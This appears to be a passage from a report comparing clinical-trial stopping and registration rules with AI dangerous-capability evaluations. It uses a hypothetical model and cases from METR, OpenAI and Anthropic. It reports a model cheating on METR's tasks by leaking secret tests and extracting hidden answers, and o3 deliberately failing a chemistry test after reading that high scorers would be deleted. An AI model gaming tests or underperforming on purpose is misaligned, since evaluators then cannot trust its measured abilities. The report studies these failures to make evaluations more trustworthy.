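The last two columns are not directly comparable, because the trial requires significant evidence, while the developer in this example only needs an average score below the threshold. But system cards often compare scores with thresholds in this way. The opposite rule, which lets staff stop early only when the model reaches the threshold, produces false alarms instead.

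*Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's two-page note explaining to doctors the usual correction for repeated looks at data, which is to require stronger evidence at each look. McPherson showed that researchers who check their data ten times can keep the overall error at 5% by accepting only results significant at the 1.07% level.

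Two corrections became standard. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method uses the same strict significance level at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method, the common scheme described earlier, relaxes the level with each look. With five looks, it requires a difference of 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors at look *k*.

| Look | Significance level, Pocock | Significance level, O'Brien–Fleming |
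|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Both methods keep the overall error rate at 5%. Many trial statisticians came to prefer the second, which makes it hard to stop a trial because of lucky early results but has little downside if the trial runs to its end. A later method by Gordon Lan and David DeMets lets researchers change when they look at the data, if they decide beforehand how to spread the permitted error over the trial. That would suit AI developers, whose training runs often finish early or late.

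A developer could apply these corrections to a claim of safety. If Larch's staff ran the 40 tasks in five batches and used the O'Brien–Fleming levels, Larch could solve at most 13 tasks for its final score to be significantly below the threshold of 20. Its actual score of 18 is well above that limit and would not support the claim.

But the corrections deal only with chance. They assume that the quantity being measured stays the same while the data accumulate, as a drug's effect is supposed to, and elicitation changes that quantity. Suppose that on day 7 of the invented curve, staff run the model on 1,000 tasks and it solves 30%. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so the score is almost 14 standard errors below the 50% threshold. Even the first O'Brien–Fleming look requires fewer than 5. The staff could report with great confidence that the model is below the threshold, but this would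 be true only of what it can do after seven days of elicitation. With more elicitation, it can reach 60%. Running another 1,000 tasks on day 7 would make the 30% estimate more precise but wouldn't show that the model can do better.

A test plan therefore needs one rule for how many tasks to run and how many times to look at the results, and another for how much effort to put into elicitation. Testers can borrow the first from medicine almost unchanged. For the second, they have to show that more effort no longer raises the score, and no significance level can substitute for that evidence.

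### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Some choices remain after testing ends. In 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI provided good access by the standards of such work: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up its own agent software.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks.

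GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task did not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

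| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Each way of scoring a stolen answer has a drawback. A model that steals the answer to a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and many real tasks have no hidden answer to steal. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed for its estimate.

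METR published all three estimates but did not consider any of them a robust measurement. The confidence intervals do not show which estimate is right, because each interval measures only the effect of chance under one scoring method. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and none of that difference comes from collecting more data or testing another checkpoint.

METR still gave a safety judgement, saying it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement may well be sound, but it rests less on METR's own tests than a reader might expect from an independent evaluation.

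OpenAI also had to review and approve the post before METR could publish it. They informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

A developer in METR's position could have reported only 11.3 hours and truthfully said that it had followed its standard method. A scoring rule registered in advance would have prevented it from choosing among the three figures after seeing them, but would not have made 11.3 hours a good estimate. Testers would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks to get a good estimate, which takes more time. A good plan would therefore require developers to publish the result under every reasonable scoring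 method, and would prevent them from claiming that a model is below a threshold unless every result is below it.

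## Whether developers select favourable results or run out of time

Developers have room to choose a convenient figure, but they may not do so. A low score in a system card could also come from staff who had only ten days to test the model before launch. How much readers should distrust a score depends on the cause. Rushed testing makes scores too low in general, including for skills the company would like to advertise, while selection makes them too low mainly just below a threshold, where readers depend on them most.

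### What selection would leave behind

The most direct evidence of selection would be decisions that depend on the results. A developer that reruns a test after a high score but accepts a low score the first time is selecting, even if it has a good technical reason for each rerun. Outsiders seldom see these decisions. Editors at the New England Journal of Medicine learned how Merck had chosen its cut-off date for counting heart attacks only because they pressed the company years later.

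Unreported runs would also be evidence of selective reporting if their results were less favourable than the published ones. So would consistently higher scores when outsiders repeat a test on the released model with the same tools and budget, since these would show that the original score was too low. The budgets have to match because a higher score from a much larger token budget may show only that the developer stopped early.

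A single score just below a threshold proves little, but many of them would be suspicious. Suppose ten reports give scores within a few points of their thresholds. If scores that close are equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that nine or more fall below is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Even that result could have an innocent explanation, such as companies setting new thresholds slightly above what their current models can do. The test also can't be used for CB-2 or other thresholds without a published score.

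### Shortened tests and missing cards

In April 2025 the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said it took two months to discover some dangerous capabilities. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

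Not all testers were limited to the shortest figure, since METR worked on o3 for about three weeks. OpenAI's reply is reasonable for tests that a computer can run overnight. It is less convincing for the slow work of adapting tools to a new model, which greatly changed METR's results for o1-preview. But the report is evidence of haste rather than selection, because a one-week limit set before anyone knows the scores restricts what testers can find, whatever the result would have been.

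Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. During those weeks, the public could use the model but could not read any test results.

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research. They could find no public safety tests of it. They had noticed the gap after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on the previous Pro model instead of the cheaper one. The previous Pro model scored considerably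 higher than the cheaper one.

Commenters pointed out that Pro is probably not a separate model. It seems to use the same weights as Thinking, with software that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best. OpenAI had published no separate card for such versions since o3-pro in 2025, and others had already complained about the lack of cards. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post prominently but kept their recommendations, because people can misuse the whole system, including the software.

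The correction makes concealment less likely, because OpenAI was following an existing practice rather than reacting to a bad result. The rationale for the practice is that testing the underlying model with enough repeated attempts should reveal most of what it can do with the Pro software. For GPT-5, OpenAI treated results from the ordinary version as strong proxies for Pro in most areas, but ran its biological tests on Pro as well because the ordinary version was near the High threshold. A company trying to avoid unwelcome scores would have skipped those extra tests. Still, readers of the GPT-5.4 card could not tell whether OpenAI had repeated this check. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had fairly asked in the case of o3-pro that the company say so if it skips a full assessment because it expects little change.

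### What companies can keep out of an outside review

Companies have more obvious opportunities to be selective when outsiders write about them. In METR's pilot with four companies, each could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information. METR says it prepared a private report for each company before that approval, so a company could apparently have learned METR's opinion of it and then withdrawn. There is no sign that any company did, but readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left. Medicine adopted trial registration to deal with the same problem.

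METR also admitted that it set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. It said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers cannot verify this, but METR volunteered the weaknesses of its own arrangement, so it had little reason to mislead them.

Some redactions have been minor. Sato, of METR, listed on LessWrong what METR had removed from its evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. Sato wrote that none of this had affected the conclusions.

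For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare the public version with the full one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but warned that its own practices at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review. The arrangement was weaker for one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. That section relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left that material out.

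The August 2026 report offers better evidence, because METR read the private version and could describe some of the differences between it and the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misalignment. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

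The section on automated research contains the clearest example of a favourable choice. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

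Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the doubt, which mattered because METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk. Larch's card similarly listed 18 out of 40 without mentioning that the score was still rising. We can't tell from the two texts whether someone at Anthropic wanted to reassure readers or was just shortening a paragraph.

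METR's later assessment of research at Anthropic shows how much a company can withhold while cooperating. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

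These redactions left the main conclusion visible, which was unflattering to a company that warns about the speed of AI progress, but prevented readers from checking it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so someone else might have read it differently. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the material was commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

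Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. That offers limited reassurance, because Anthropic presumably knew the answer already and so could have dropped the check to avoid an unfavourable result. It may also have had an ordinary reason, such as the staff time the check required.

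The terms are improving in one respect. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people at the evaluator METR employee-like access"; 春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the staff's risk analysis. But the November assessment showed that a company without a veto can still remove most of the important evidence.

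### Bad news that companies published anyway

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low and disclosed a serious failure of its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this gap by testing the public product. The report would be hard to explain if companies consistently chose what made them look safe.

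Other admissions concerned training and internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a production run in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with disclosing alarming things that it did not have to, assuming it had not left out the worst. Anthropic also listed, as a limitation of its own risk report, that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed.

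Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders publish unflattering findings. METR announced in March 2026 that one of its staff had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In October, it announced that a similar three-week exercise had found weaknesses at OpenAI. Anthropic had earlier published Apollo Research's advice not to deploy a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.

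These disclosures are good evidence against a general policy of hiding bad results. They are weaker evidence about rule-out claims, because a company can publish a mistake it has already corrected without changing its plans, whereas a score above a threshold would oblige it to restrict or delay a product. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as possibly Critical before the tests were complete is more persuasive, because the company accepted restrictions it might have avoided by reading the evidence slightly more optimistically.

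Anthropic also accepted a setback in November 2026 when it postponed its next pretraining run to work on security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continued. The delay is evidence against the idea that Anthropic always puts speed first, but it is weak evidence about whether developers select favourable results, because no incident had prompted it and there was no unwelcome test result to suppress or accept. A better test would be a delay that a company announced because a score was still rising when planned testing ended.

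### Comparing reports with later tests

In a few cases, what a developer reported can be compared with what outsiders found afterwards. One is the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate, partly because the staff survey was small and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative when summarising the survey. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because its own later tests, and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field, suggested that the model could not do the work.

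So Anthropic's conclusion was sounder than its argument for it. Miscounting the answer favoured the company, but one such error could easily be carelessness. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar judgement about a different risk from the same model. It agreed that the risk was very low, but its confidence depended partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that nobody has on release day.

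SecureBio's retest of o3 found progress that OpenAI's easier virology test had missed. This suggests the opposite, though the difference came from the test's design rather than from a hidden run. These examples are too few and too different from one another to establish a pattern.

A larger study could distinguish selecting favourable results from running out of time. Independent testers would retest the released version of every model that has a published dangerous-capability score, using the same tasks. They would test each model once with the developer's settings and once with the best methods they could devise in a fixed time, and record the gap between each new score and the published one. The first retest would detect a published score that was low because of an unrepresentative checkpoint or a lucky run. The second would also detect abilities that the developer missed by stopping early.

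| Comparison | If developers ran out of time | If developers selected low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for models just below a threshold and for models far below it | Similar, given similar testing time | Larger just below the threshold |
| Gap for skills that customers pay for, such as coding | Published scores too low here as well | Published scores accurate or too high |
| Published scores close to a threshold | Fall on both sides | Mostly fall below it |
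| Gap when the developer had more time | Smaller | Much the same |

Models far below a threshold serve as a control group, because their developers had no reason to push the scores lower. Coding scores serve as another control, except for cyber tests, because the coding skills that customers want are also the dangerous ones there.

The study would not need an enormous sample. Suppose developers understate scores near a threshold by 3.5 points, the effect of reporting the lowest of five checkpoints in the earlier example, and that chance makes the gaps vary with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Testers would need

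*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4.2² / 3.5² ≈ 23

reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% error rate. Real gaps would vary more, since companies use different tests, so fifty or a hundred in each group might be more realistic. One company would take years to produce that many, but several companies that each report on several dangers could do so sooner.

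Much of the difficulty would be access. Outsiders would need the private tasks, a helpful-only version of the final model, and the exact version the developer released, which it may since have updated. They can do part of the work without any of this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's own tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Mahajan and the co-author propose that one to three people at an existing organisation keep a set of tests ready and run it whenever a company releases a major model without a substantial card. If they also ran it on models with good cards, the results would gradually provide the missing comparison.

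### One remedy for two faults

The cases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic suggest that developers run out of time more than they select favourable results. Testers have had little time, developers have published cards late, and Anthropic's staff described working under time pressure on Claude Opus 4.6. None of these cases shows a developer choosing a checkpoint or stopping date to keep a dangerous-capability score below a threshold. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers do not publish the lists of runs and dated plans that would reveal such a choice. There is stronger evidence that developers make favourable choices about what to publish. Anthropic omitted its doubt about the factor of 2, and companies have kept the right to remove evidence from outside reviews.

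There may also be no clear answer about motive. Someone with a deadline has a reason to look for a fault in the test if the score is worrying, but can stop testing if it is reassuring. They may still honestly believe that time ran out. Investigators would need internal messages to establish what happened, and even those might not be enough.

A fixed minimum of testing, with a rule that an unfinished test supports no claim of safety, works against both selective reporting and rushed testing. It gives hurried staff a reason to delay the launch, and it stops developers from benefiting when they end a test early because the results look good. Publishing a full list of runs also helps with both problems, since readers can see that a result is missing without knowing why.

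The motive would still affect how strictly anyone has to enforce such a rule. If the problem is mostly haste, companies might welcome a common minimum, because none would lose ground to a rival that tested for less time. But a developer that wanted to mislead could run its tests privately in December, learn that the model was near the threshold, and file a modest plan in January. To catch that, an auditor would need records of the developer's computing use from before it filed the plan, not only the results it chose to submit.

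## Whether clinical-trial rules would work for AI models, and at what cost

Medical researchers have worked under rules on trial registration and planned stopping for about twenty years, and have often broken them. Other researchers have counted the breaches and tried to measure what the rules achieved. Their findings suggest what similar rules might do for AI evaluations, although several differences between AI models and drugs affect the comparison.

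### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart treatments, each funded by a US government institute and costing more than $500,000 a year. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

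If registration caused the fall, it probably did so by limiting researchers' choice of main outcome. Before 2000, they could measure many outcomes and present the most successful as the main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one, so nearly half might have reported a success under the old practice.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the change and do not claim that registration caused it. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so they did not face tougher comparisons. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Also, 12 of the 25 later trials first received funding before the 1997 law that created the register, so registration could have affected how researchers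 reported those trials' results, but not the trials' original design.

Broader comparisons have found a smaller effect or none. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials that addressed the same medical question. Trials not registered in advance tended to show larger benefits, with odds ratios 0.81 times those of registered trials (lower means more benefit). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so the difference could be due to chance. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found that 53% of registered acupuncture trials and 56% of unregistered ones had a significant main result. Registration probably reduces selective reporting somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 57% to 8%.

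### Trials that stopped early

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 similar trials that did not. The relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early as in the others. If the other trials found that a drug cut the risk by 20%, a trial that stopped early would typically report a cut of 43%.

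Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference once Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcome events, such as deaths or strokes, in each trial. The ratio was 0.37 for trials that stopped with fewer than 200 events and 0.88 for those with more than 500.

Several statisticians thought the comparison was unfair. A trial stops early because its results are unusually good, so a group of such trials will include many whose results were good partly by chance. In a letter to the journal, Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor (2010) compared grouping trials this way to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group afterwards. Berry and Viele later argued similarly on the podcast *In the Interim...* that bias should be averaged over all the trials run under a stopping rule, including those that continue. The argument is sound, though Berry's firm has a commercial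 interest in the question because it designs trials that adapt to their results.

Bassler and colleagues replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when they compared the trials that stopped early with all the trials combined. The two sides were partly answering different questions. A stopping rule can work well on average, but a reader of a single trial that stopped early should expect the true benefit to be smaller than reported.

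Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, avoided the problem of comparison groups by simulating a million trials in which they knew the true effect. In typical trials that stopped early, the true benefit was about two thirds of the reported benefit, but the drug was actually harmful in fewer than 1% of them.

Larch's schedule allows early stopping only when the model reaches a danger threshold, so any exaggeration would make the model look more dangerous than it is. That is the safer error, but readers shouldn't treat the score as precise.

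Reports of trials stopped early for benefit were often incomplete. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori et al., 2005) found that 94% of 143 reports left out at least one important detail, such as the planned size of the trial or whether a stopping rule had informed the decision. A rule for AI evaluations would likewise be of little use to readers if the report did not explain why testing ended.

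### Outcomes that changed after registration

Registration also depends on someone comparing the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015, and found undeclared differences in 58. The trials' researchers had correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them.

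Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. None appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine or JAMA, which had both required trial registration since 2005.

Editors at the Annals of Internal Medicine objected to the method, arguing that registry entries are often vague or out of date and that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice. They wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is a reasonable argument for allowing changes, but Goldacre and colleagues already accepted any change that a trial's researchers had declared. A better reason for caution is that Goldacre's team did not judge whether each difference affected a trial's conclusions, so their figures don't show that 58 trials misled readers about a treatment.

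The New England Journal of Medicine's editors also said that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. The comparison took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial, and few readers will spend that long. AI companies publish far fewer major evaluation reports than medical journals publish trials, so an auditor could spend a day on each. The developer's contract with the auditor should require this comparison and let the auditor publish the result.

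### When the aim is to find nothing

A developer usually hopes to find no dangerous capability, so its test is more like a non-inferiority trial than an ordinary drug trial. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Researchers first choose a margin, such as 2 percentage points more strokes, and the new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within that margin. Larch's result of 18 out of 40 would fail a similar rule, because its 95% confidence interval, from about 12 to 24, includes the threshold of 20.

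Carelessness makes a non-inferiority trial more likely to give the company the result it wants. If patients forget their tablets or doctors record strokes badly, the two drugs will look more alike than they are. In an ordinary trial, the same mistakes would usually make it harder for a company to show that its drug works. In a test of Larch, a broken tool, a small token budget or a grader that rejects correct answers would lower the score and so make the model look safer.

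Crashed runs also need different treatment. In an ordinary trial, analysts count every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who never took the drug. This is cautious when a company wants to show a difference, but can be too lenient when it wants to show similarity. Similarly, counting a crashed run as a failure by the model is lenient towards the developer. Larch solved 18 of 40 tasks, or 45%. If six of its 22 failures were due to software crashes, it solved 18 of the 34 tasks that ran properly, or 53%, which is above the threshold of half. The developer should report both figures and rerun the six tasks.

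#### Assay sensitivity and positive controls

A non-inferiority trial also needs assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Without it, two drugs may look equally good only because the trial could not detect a difference. Researchers can check for assay sensitivity by adding a placebo group. If the established drug does no better than the placebo, the trial has failed as a test, regardless of its result for the new drug.

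AIM-HIGH, a heart trial of niacin, shows how a null result can mislead. *Niacin Alternatives for Dyslipidemia* points out that patients in the comparison group also received some niacin, which narrowed the difference between the groups. Almost 20% of patients in both groups had stopped taking niacin only 30 days before joining. The trial may have found nothing because it was a weak test. Kaplan and Irvin counted AIM-HIGH among the null results after 2000, so better reporting is not the only possible reason for those results.

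An AI developer could use a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. Suppose outside experts have shown that an older model, Birch, can solve 26 of the 40 tasks used to test Larch. Larch's developer would test Birch with the same software, token budget and effort that it gave Larch. If Birch solved about 26, readers would have some evidence that the set-up can bring out this kind of skill. If Birch solved only 15, readers could learn very little from Larch's score of 18.

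Staff could also train a copy of Larch to use certain skills only when it receives a password. A second team, without the password, would try to recover those skills. If the team recovered only half of them, the developer should assume that its elicitation may also miss many of Larch's skills.

Positive controls are hardest to find where developers most need them. For example, it may be that no existing model has reached Larch's second threshold of 32 tasks. Human experts could show that the tasks are solvable, but not that staff would get a capable model to solve them. A locked copy could hide only skills that staff already know how to teach a model.

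### Models that change and models that recognise tests

A drug's formula normally stays the same throughout a trial, while a developer may keep training its model during testing. This makes it difficult to say in advance exactly which checkpoint will be tested, but the evaluation plan can set a rule for choosing it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that preregistration can work for released models. Its researchers tested 14 existing models, then registered a protocol on 25 March 2026 for mid-tier conversational models that four companies would release after that date. They excluded "mini", "lite" and other special-purpose versions. Six later models qualified. A developer could similarly register a rule for which checkpoints to test, such as "the checkpoint we intend to release, and every checkpoint that staff use internally".

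Models also keep changing after testing, and medicine has a partial precedent for this. A company that changes how it makes a tablet can often avoid repeating the whole trial by showing that the new version delivers the drug to the blood in the same way. Larch's brief retest serves a similar purpose but is less reassuring, because late training can improve some skills much more than others.

The date of registration also matters. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, lists its departures from its registered protocol and states that the protocol was registered before the preprint appeared. A plan registered before a preprint could still have been written after the results were known, so Larch's schedule requires filing before the first test.

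Clinical-trial rules are less useful for models that underperform on purpose. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 saw a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test, then submitted answers that earned a failing score. Drug trials deal with a milder problem by not telling patients which treatment they are getting, but evaluators can't reliably hide from a model that it is being tested.

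A positive control doesn't solve this problem either, because Birch might perform as well as it can while Larch deliberately underperforms. To check for this, staff could read Larch's reasoning, disguise some tasks as ordinary work, and train a copy of Larch on correct answers to similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable and giving outside evaluators deeper access. Under the plan, staff should treat the result as inconclusive if they find signs of deliberate underperformance.

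Publishing a plan could make matters worse because future models may learn from it what the tests look like. Developers should therefore keep the wording and format of tasks private.

### Results that are dangerous to publish

Trial registers are public, but publishing a full plan for testing biological or cyber abilities could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests three levels of disclosure for biological tests. The public would usually learn the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted experts would also see detailed threat models and the methods staff used to enhance the model. Only the developer and the few others who need them would see specific vulnerabilities and private datasets.

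The Forum's members did not agree on whether elicitation methods should be public, but the brief suggests that developers might be able to publish how much effort they spent, such as the number of hours, without revealing their methods. This matters for stopping rules because readers can judge an elicitation budget without knowing exactly how staff used it.

The following arrangement adapts these levels to Larch's intrusion tests.

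| Part of the plan or report | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Thresholds, checkpoints, staff time, attempts per task and stopping rule | Public from the day of filing |
| Tools and fine-tuning methods | Auditor at filing; trusted experts with the report |
| Tasks and solutions | Auditor at filing; one harmless example public with the report |
| Main scores and the reason testing stopped | Public with the report |
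| A specific flaw that testers found | Developer, auditor and affected organisations until somebody fixes it |

The developer would use hashes to seal the confidential parts, as in the original schedule. Secrecy would still weaken the safety claim, because fewer people could look for mistakes.

The Frontier Model Forum also allows the level of disclosure to depend on the results. That is sensible when a test reveals a usable attack, but it lets developers hide an awkward score by calling it hazardous. The plan should therefore list what the developer will publish whatever the results, including where each score falls relative to the threshold. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. They argue that the details of such a test are less likely to help an attacker and that outsiders need them to check the claim. The details are less likely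 to help an attacker only if the claim is correct, so an auditor should check them for hazards before they become public.

### Planned and exploratory findings

A fixed plan can miss dangers that nobody expected. Clinical researchers handle this by separating planned analyses from exploratory ones. They may report anything they notice, but they should label unplanned findings and confirm them in a new study before relying on them, because a large trial allows so many comparisons that some will look impressive by chance.

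Doctors act on less proof when patients may be coming to harm. The diabetes part of ACCORD, one of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's study, found no significant effect on its main outcome, a combination of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. But its most important result was significantly more deaths overall in the treatment group, which a reader who looked only at the main outcome would have missed.

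AI developers should likewise act on unplanned signs of danger but not rely on unplanned signs of safety. Suppose staff are testing whether Larch can break into computers, and they see it persuade a simulated employee to reveal a password. Because persuasion was not in the test plan, they should record this as exploratory. They should also apply temporary safeguards if the finding looks serious, and add a planned test for the next checkpoint. If they instead notice that Larch does badly on a new set of tasks, they may report that too, but they shouldn't use it to claim that Larch has not reached a threshold.

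### The Bayesian objection to stopping rules

Many Bayesian statisticians think the reason an experiment stopped does not affect what its data show. In their approach, data change a belief only through the likelihood, the probability of those data under each hypothesis.

Suppose one tester decides to run 40 tasks, while another decides to continue until the model has failed 22 times. Both happen to see 18 successes and 22 failures. If the model has a success rate of *p*, the likelihood is proportional in both cases to

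*p*¹⁸ (1 − *p*)²².

If both testers initially thought every success rate was equally likely, both should now think there is a 27% chance that the model's true rate is at least half. A conventional significance test can produce different results for the two testers, because the calculation also depends on results they might have seen but did not. Bayesians find it strange that a tester's private intentions should affect what the same 40 results mean.

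The argument is valid, but it assumes that readers see all the data. Suppose Larch's staff ran two batches of 40 fresh tasks, got 18 successes in the first and 23 in the second, and published only the first. A reader would calculate a 27% chance that the true success rate is at least half. With both batches, the reader would calculate 59%.

It also assumes that the decision to stop depends only on results that the reader can see. If the head of testing stops because a colleague has found a promising new tool, that decision is evidence that the score would have risen. Like the O'Brien–Fleming method, it does not account for elicitation raising the success rate.

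A Bayesian reader could do without the corrections clinical trials use for repeated looks at the data, but would still need a complete list of runs and a separate rule for elicitation. Regulators also have a reason to keep stopping rules, because they want to know how often developers will wrongly call a model safe. A developer that is initially overconfident about its models will make that mistake more often if it can stop testing whenever it likes.

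In another 2010 letter about Bassler and colleagues' study, Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes recommended adjusting surprisingly large effects towards what other evidence makes plausible. The same adjustment would help with surprisingly low scores. If Larch solved 18 tasks but results from similar models suggested it should solve about 24, a reader who weighted the two equally would estimate 21.

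### The cost in days

Larch's schedule delayed its release by four weeks, but the delay would probably be shorter for most models. The table uses the same assumptions as before, including two weeks to install safeguards. Its last column also assumes that outside evaluators are guaranteed access to checkpoint D for 20 business days.

| Result of testing | Release date | Delay | Delay with the outside guarantee |
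|---|---|---|---|
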